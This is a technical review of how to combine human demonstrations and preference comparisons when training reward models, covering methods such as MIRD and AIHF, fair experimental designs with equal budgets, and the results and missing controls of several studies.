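The last test gave toast a reward of 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the rewards always produced toast. The MIRD methods favored the larger reward least often, because they compare the behavior each reward produces and mostly ignore its size. This is useful when the sources have different, unknown scales. But their agents sometimes did nothing, because the IRL step could assign dough a negative reward when the simulated trajectories contained only toast.

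These results come from five random seeds in one toy environment, with rewards that the researchers wrote by hand or inferred from the starting state. MIRD needs linear rewards, known dynamics and a list of all possible states, and every sample takes a full IRL run. Brown and colleagues cite the amount of computation and these restrictions as reasons for developing LEOPARD. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a policy could replace either input reward, so a developer could in principle mix responses from an SFT model with responses from a policy trained on comparisons. Fitting a neural reward to each mixture would still take a lot of computation.

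### Choosing a remedy

Averaging the sources is the right response to noise, and it can also help when their errors are in opposite directions. In one of Helveston and colleagues' simulations, survey answers understated how much buyers valued a feature, while an omitted variable made the purchase data overstate it. The pooled estimate was closer to the truth than either source's estimate, although the likelihood-ratio test rejected pooling every time. When both sources erred in the same direction by similar amounts, pooling didn't help, and the test rejected it in only 12% of runs. Developers rarely know which of these cases applies to their data.

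Anyone who wants a compromise between the two sources should fit one reward to them jointly instead of training two rewards and averaging their scores. In a lunar landing task, Baur and colleagues' joint method scored 94 using all four kinds of feedback, where a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one scores 100. Averaging separately trained rewards scored 60, probably because the rewards were on different scales.

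Giving one source authority makes the decision explicit, and it is a good choice when the checks have identified the cause of the disagreement. If the experts prefer B once they see it, the raters should decide between A and B, and the demonstrations can still supply a score for C. Authority can also vary by subject, with specialists deciding medical facts and ordinary users deciding tone. Assigning authority by job title risks letting raters who respond to formatting overrule experts who are correct, and no later training loss would reveal the error.

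A reward model can also take the source of the data, demonstrator or rater, as an input and share most of its weights between the two. It then learns from both groups without assuming they have the same reward, and a developer can see where their rewards differ. Economists do something similar when they pool only the preferences that pass the test and estimate the rest separately. But the policy still has to be trained on a single score, so someone must first choose one source or a mixture of the two.

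Sometimes demonstrators and raters conflict because they gave feedback in different contexts. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats a reward written for one environment as evidence only about good behaviour in that environment, then infers a distribution over the common reward. In its user studies, people designed separate rewards in 51% less time than one reward for all environments. In follow-up tests, planning with the resulting distribution reduced regret by 44%. This method would suit a case where experts wrote about difficult medical questions and raters judged casual chat. It doesn't help with the running example, where both groups responded to the same prompt.

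Keeping the uncertainty, as MIRD does, is most valuable when a mistake is hard to reverse and a cautious action exists. A robot can make dough and wait. A chatbot can ask which kind of answer the user wants, but it can't do that on every prompt without annoying the user. Simple forms of caution can also give arbitrary results. If a developer scores each response by the lower of the two sources' rewards, the winner can depend on the arbitrary constant added to each source's rewards. With R(A) fixed at 0, B's lower score is −0.69 and A wins. With R(B) fixed at 0, A's lower score is −1.39 and B wins.

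Asking the demonstrators and raters again is the only remedy that adds evidence about the disagreement itself. *Active reward learning from multiple teachers* (Barnett, 2023) finds that evaluating the different sources of feedback makes reward learning more accurate and efficient, which is a reason to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The prompts whose ranking changes with w are the obvious ones to send back. Asking takes time, and the original annotators may have moved on. A single answer isn't enough, given how often people reversed slight preferences within three days. If the experts have seen B, understood why the raters like it and still prefer A, further questions will mostly confirm that the two groups disagree. Whoever is responsible for the policy then has to decide whose judgment to follow on that kind of prompt.

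## Testing whether the combination beats either source alone

Even when a reward model fits both demonstrations and comparisons well, spending the same money on one source alone might have produced a better policy. Only an experiment that trains policies on the combination and on each source alone, with the same budget, can settle this, and few papers report one. Most compare a new method of using both sources with an older one.

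### What a fair test needs

Whether both sources are worth collecting is a separate question from whether a joint objective uses them better than a sequential combination. Answering both takes four versions of the experiment, called arms. Suppose a demonstration costs $2, a comparison costs $1 and the budget is $20,000:

| Arm | Data | What remains unexplained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10,000 demonstrations | Whether the comparisons added anything |
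| Comparisons only | 20,000 comparisons | Whether more comparisons would have done the demonstrations' work |
| Sequential | 5,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | Whether a gain comes from the joint objective or simply from having both sources |
| Joint | The same data as the sequential arm | Whether training in stages wastes information |

The prices of demonstrations and comparisons vary a lot. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid about $0.0023 for each demonstration GPT-4o wrote and $0.0011 for each comparison it made. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. A specialist's demonstration could cost far more, so it is worth checking whether the winning arm changes with the ratio of demonstration price to comparison price.

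The demonstrations-only arm should include both imitation and a second stage that learns a reward from the demonstrations and trains on it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues used such a stage to raise an SFT model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 24% to 33%. If a mixed arm beats plain SFT, the gain may therefore come from this stage rather than from the preference comparisons.

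All arms should start from the same checkpoint, one that has had a small SFT stage on demonstrations not used in the experiment. If the checkpoint has already trained on the experiment's demonstrations, the comparisons-only arm has used them too. If the checkpoint is a raw pretrained model, that arm may fail because the model can't yet produce answers in the right format.

Each arm should also get the same compute, including the same number of settings tried. AIHF needs a further control because it keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest responses, whereas ordinary RLHF fits the reward model once. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The policy's true score rose over four rounds, even though the reward model's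 loss included no demonstrations. The gains were largest when each reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and for most methods they diminished after the third round. A fair control for AIHF would therefore split the comparisons-only arm's budget across several such rounds.

The judge of the final policies must not share the training labels' mistakes. If GPT-4 labelled the comparisons, a GPT-4 judge will reward a policy for learning GPT-4's biases. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth instead of human judges. It labelled the training comparisons and scored the final policies, while the reward models under test had only 70 or 160 million parameters. This design made it practical to run most settings with eight random seeds, but it can't detect errors that real raters and a real judge would share.

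The running example shows how much the judge and the seeds can affect the results. Suppose independent judges compare each policy's responses with A. They prefer B to A 80% of the time and C to A 10% of the time, and they split evenly when the policy also writes A. As before, a reward model trained only on comparisons gives C an arbitrary score. The table uses λ = 1 and w = 1, with a uniform reference policy for every arm except the sequential one.

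| Arm | Win rate if C's arbitrary score is 0 | Win rate if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55% | 55% |
| Comparisons only | 63% | 23% |
| Sequential | 67% | 38% |
| Joint | 62% | 62% |

A single run could show the sequential arm winning by 5 points or losing to the joint arm by 24. Doubling the data in the single-source arms, in the same proportions, would not change their figures. The judges also have to see responses like C, because if they scored only A and B, the comparisons-only arm would get 74% in both cases and look like the best of the four.

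### AIHF with small language models

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared pairs of model responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They took 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations and used other pairs as comparisons. The policies were 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, and the reward model had 1.4 billion parameters. They scored the results with a public 7-billion-parameter reward model from another group.

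| Method | 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| RLHF | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.10 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
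| AIHF | 1.17 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.07 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF is large for this kind of experiment. With 5,000 comparisons, it outscored RLHF with 10,000. Li and colleagues also found that AIHF's policy stayed closer to the SFT model than RLHF's did, so it didn't get its higher score by drifting further. AIHF also eventually beat RLHF in runs with models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

The results come from three trials, which is enough to detect a gap of this size but not the smaller ones. If scores vary between runs by about 0.1, detecting a true difference of 0.1 80% of the time takes about 16 runs of each method. The table therefore can't show, for example, whether adding an SFT loss to DPO is better or worse than RLHF.

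The source of the demonstrations is a bigger problem. Each demonstration was the preferred response in a human comparison, and the experiment discarded the other response. Collecting 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons took 15,000 human judgments, but RLHF's reward model trained on only 5,000 of them. A natural control would restore the discarded responses and train RLHF on all 15,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from 5,000 to 10,000 raised RLHF's score by 0.19. If every doubling did the same, RLHF would reach about 1.0 with 15,000 comparisons and 1.08 with 20,000, closing nearly two thirds of the gap in each column. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on two points, but much of AIHF's lead could come from using more of the human judgments.

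The experiment has no arm that learns a reward from the demonstrations alone, since SPIN trains only a policy. Doubling the comparisons barely changed AIHF's score, which could mean that AIHF learned mostly from the demonstrations or that a model this small had reached its limit. Running the same code with the comparison term set to zero would distinguish these explanations.

One of Li and colleagues' two starting checkpoints had been trained on every preferred response in the dataset, including the winners of the comparisons used later. Raghavendra and colleagues used separate prompts for SFT and comparison training because reusing prompts lowered performance in early runs. The overlap in Li and colleagues' experiment was present for both AIHF and RLHF, but it may not have affected them equally. They report that AIHF also outperformed RLHF when starting from a checkpoint trained only on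 the 10,000 demonstrations.

### AIHF with 7-billion-parameter models

The larger experiment drew its demonstrations from UltraChat and its comparisons from UltraFeedback, so it avoids the problem of recycled winners. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the same six benchmarks as in their weight ablation:

| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 59.46 | 42.96 | 39.88 |
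| SPIN | 60.35 | 43.66 | 39.50 |
| Zephyr β, listed as RLHF | 61.68 | 55.18 | 33.51 |
| IPO | 62.08 | 48.29 | 42.91 |
| DPO | 63.19 | 53.17 | 39.20 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 64.29 | 60.03 | 39.80 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 64.50 | 58.29 | 44.20 |
| AIHF | 64.75 | 58.38 | 40.56 |

AIHF scores 3.07 points higher than the model listed as RLHF. That model is Zephyr β, which another group trained with DPO instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' own DPO model scores 1.51 points higher than Zephyr β, so differences in how the two groups ran DPO can account for about half of AIHF's apparent lead over RLHF.

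AIHF scores an average of 1.56 points higher than Li and colleagues' own DPO model across six benchmarks. More than half of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, and the average lead on the other five is 0.83. The results have no error bars. AIHF also differs from DPO in ways other than its use of demonstrations, because it has a separate reward model and trains the policy on fresh responses. Li and colleagues did fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons, but they list no policy trained on it in the same way as AIHF's. Comparing AIHF with such a policy would have been the most informative test, because only the reward model's training data would have differed.

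The starting model had already trained on UltraChat, so the DPO baseline combines the two sources sequentially, which makes it a suitable baseline for a joint method. But no arm tests the comparisons without the demonstrations, so the experiment can't establish whether collecting 208,000 demonstrations was worthwhile. It suggests only that using them again helped a little.

The demonstrations still contained information that SFT had missed. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues started from this checkpoint and alternated reward and policy updates, using only UltraChat. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. This would be a useful demonstrations-only baseline for AIHF, but they report AIHF on different tests.

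Li and colleagues also compared the reward models directly on RewardBench:

| Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| Comparisons and demonstration contrasts | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

The average score rises by 1.48 points, but the gain is concentrated in reasoning, which rises by 7.53. Both chat scores fall slightly, and safety barely changes. These results are no evidence that adding demonstrations helps a reward model judge ordinary conversation.

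The gain in reasoning could also come from the prompts rather than the format of the feedback. UltraChat may contain prompts that UltraFeedback lacks, and comparisons on those prompts might have helped as much. *URPO* (2025), which trains one language model as both policy and judge, offers some support for this. Doubling the ratio of comparisons to reasoning problems raised its RewardBench average only from 85.15 to 85.31, and the paper concludes that adding reasoning problems improves judgment more than relying on comparisons alone. Its reasoning problems aren't demonstrations, but the result suggests that the subject of the data can matter more than the number of comparisons.

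Style is another possible cause, because the initial SFT model wrote the losing response in every pair built from a demonstration. Anyone repeating the test should check whether the correct and incorrect solutions in the reasoning pairs come from different authors. If they do, a reward model could pick the correct solution by its style, without following the reasoning.

### AIHF when the true reward is known

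Li and colleagues' robot experiments are a better test of joint against sequential training, because both methods had 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons. They used three simulated robots and scored the policies with the simulator's true reward. RLHF, the sequential method, started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations, while AIHF, the joint method, started from a random one. AIHF still scored higher on all three robots, averaged over three runs.

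The demonstrations were much better than the behaviour in the comparisons. For the hopping robot, the demonstrations scored 3,560 on average, the preferred clips 3,025 and the rejected clips 2,345. The comparisons therefore gave RLHF's reward model no examples of excellent behaviour, and its policy failed to improve on imitation. AIHF's reward model was also trained on the demonstrations and learned to score them highly. One would expect joint training to help in this situation, which is a realistic one. But with demonstrations this good, IRL alone might have done just as well, and the experiment did not test it.

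In another test, language models completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. Li and colleagues used 3,000 demonstrations with 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons. They plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is a good way to compare methods because a policy can often raise its reward by moving further from the reference. AIHF had the higher reward at almost every distance, although it could score lower early in training.

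They also compared the distributions of scores that each learned reward gave to its own policy's reviews with the classifier's distribution. AIHF's distribution was close to the classifier's, but RLHF's was not. That is encouraging, but two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while ranking the reviews in opposite orders. The fraction of pairs that each learned reward ranks correctly would be more informative.

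All the data for this test came from policies trained on the classifier's score. The best outputs became demonstrations and the rest became comparisons. This setup guaranteed that both sources reflected the same reward, so the test avoided the mismatch that makes combining them hard in practice.

### Six types of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest controlled study outside language. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including running robots and motorway driving:

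- Ratings from 1 to 10
- Comparisons
- Demonstrations
- Corrections, which replace a poor clip with a better one
- Descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
- Comparisons between two such descriptions

For each type of feedback, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 items and then trained an agent on that reward. They repeated this with five feedback datasets. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions were generally best, but demonstrations were best in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons had no consistent advantage, though they held up relatively well with less feedback.

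A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it performed. In the Humanoid environment, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated weakly with the true reward, yet the agent performed nearly as well as the expert. In Ant, some learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward but still produced poor agents. Evaluating only reward accuracy, as RewardBench does, can therefore lead to choosing the wrong training method.

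Adding noise lowered the accuracy of rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than that of rewards learned from demonstrations, which were less accurate to begin with. But the noise levels are hard to compare, because noise in comparisons mostly flipped the labels of clips with similar returns, while noise in demonstrations shifted the recorded states and actions without simulating what would have happened next. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent, most clearly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the reward model from concentrating on pairs that were nearly equal.

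One experiment combined the feedback types by putting the six learned rewards on a common scale and averaging them. On HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single type. On Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes did worse. Giving more weight to the reward models whose predictions seemed more certain didn't fix this.

Smaller combinations looked better in an earlier experiment on Half Cheetah. Every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone, and some pairs came close to the expert. Corrections were the weakest type, and including them lowered the results. These results suggest choosing sources selectively, but averaging several networks trained only on comparisons also brought the agent up to the level of one trained on the true reward. Some of the benefit of mixing may therefore come from averaging networks, which doesn't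 require a second source.

The mixtures also had more data. Six reward models with 10,000 items each used 60,000 items, compared with 10,000 for a single type. A fair control would average six networks trained on 60,000 comparisons. The six sources also weren't independent, since the demonstrations and corrections contained the same expert clips. Metz and colleagues trained the reward models separately, so their study doesn't test a joint objective.

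### Varying the ratio in language models

Raghavendra and colleagues come closest to fully testing whether language models need both sources. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes up to 20,000, and made 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of them demonstrations. Each model had SFT first and then DPO. They tested summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, across more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

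With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone did best. With more examples, mixtures did better, and the best ones usually contained more comparisons than demonstrations. In three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations.

Removing the last demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics. With 10,000 examples, using up to 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results on mathematics by 15 to 20%. The pretrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and because DPO keeps the model close to the reference policy, it was hard to teach it to write out its steps. In a sample of 50 answers, DPO alone produced some reasoning but often not in the required format. A little SFT taught the model the format, and DPO could then improve the answers. Still,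 the best mixture was just modestly better at mathematics than SFT alone.

These results held for most of the price ratios tested. Spending a larger share of the budget on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Replacing DPO with another method of training on comparisons gave similar patterns.

The study compares demonstrations-only, comparisons-only and sequential training on equal numbers of examples, which is rare. But it trains no reward model and has no arm that learns from both sources jointly. Its demonstrations may help mainly by giving DPO a better starting policy, so the best ratio of demonstrations to comparisons could be quite different for a reward model. Compute wasn't equal, since a comparison contains two responses and DPO must also run the reference model, but Raghavendra and colleagues argue that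 annotation costs much more than compute at this scale.

### The results side by side

| Study | Main result | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1B policies | AIHF 1.17, RLHF 0.71 with 5,000 comparisons; 1.19 and 0.90 with 10,000 | RLHF using all the human judgments; RLHF with repeated reward updates; reward learning from demonstrations alone |
| Li and colleagues, 7B policies | AIHF 64.75, DPO 63.19 | The same policy training on a comparisons-only reward; a start without UltraChat; repeated runs |
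| Li and colleagues, 7B reward model | 72.63 with both sources, 71.15 with comparisons | Comparisons on the demonstrations' prompts; equal annotation cost |
| Li and colleagues, robots | AIHF beats RLHF on three robots | IRL alone; RLHF with repeated reward updates |
| Metz and colleagues | Averaging six types matches the best type on one robot and disappoints on another | Equal data; averaging networks of one type; a joint objective |
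| Raghavendra and colleagues | 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations match 20,000 with 75% | A reward model; a joint objective |
| *URPO* | Doubling the share of comparisons adds 0.16 points | Demonstrations as a separate source |
| Zeng and colleagues, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | Reward learning raises the win rate from 24% to 33% | Comparisons; a mixture |

None of these studies compares all four arms at equal cost. Brown, Ek and Mullins came close with LEOPARD, on tasks outside language, by halving the budget for each source in their mixtures. No mixture performed best in every test.

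### Which data conditions favour mixing

Combining demonstrations with comparisons has helped most when comparisons were scarce. AIHF's lead over RLHF fell from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of comparisons doubled. In the robot experiments with AILP, one demonstration made a large difference when there were few comparisons but none when there were many. However, any extra information would be valuable when data is scarce, so these results don't show that demonstrations in particular were needed.

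Data quality matters as well as quantity. The case for including demonstrations in the reward is clearest in Li and colleagues' robot tests, where the demonstrations were better than anything the raters had compared. If the demonstrators are close to optimal, however, the comparisons may be unnecessary, as with LEOPARD on Lunar Lander.

For language models, the best-supported benefit of demonstrations is teaching a format that the pretrained model rarely uses. This takes few demonstrations, and SFT can do it without a demonstration term in the reward model's loss. The evidence that demonstrations also improve the reward itself is much weaker. It is mainly the gain in reasoning on RewardBench, which came with small losses in chat.

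Mixing can also hurt performance. A weak source can lower the average, as corrections did on Half Cheetah, and too many demonstrations can use up money that would be better spent on comparisons. The best ratio also changes with the budget, which makes small pilots misleading. A developer who plans to buy 10,000 examples and tests the arms with 500 will probably find that SFT alone does best, although a mixture would do better at full size. Running the pilot at two or three budgets costs more, but it shows whether the mixture gains on SFT as the budget grows.
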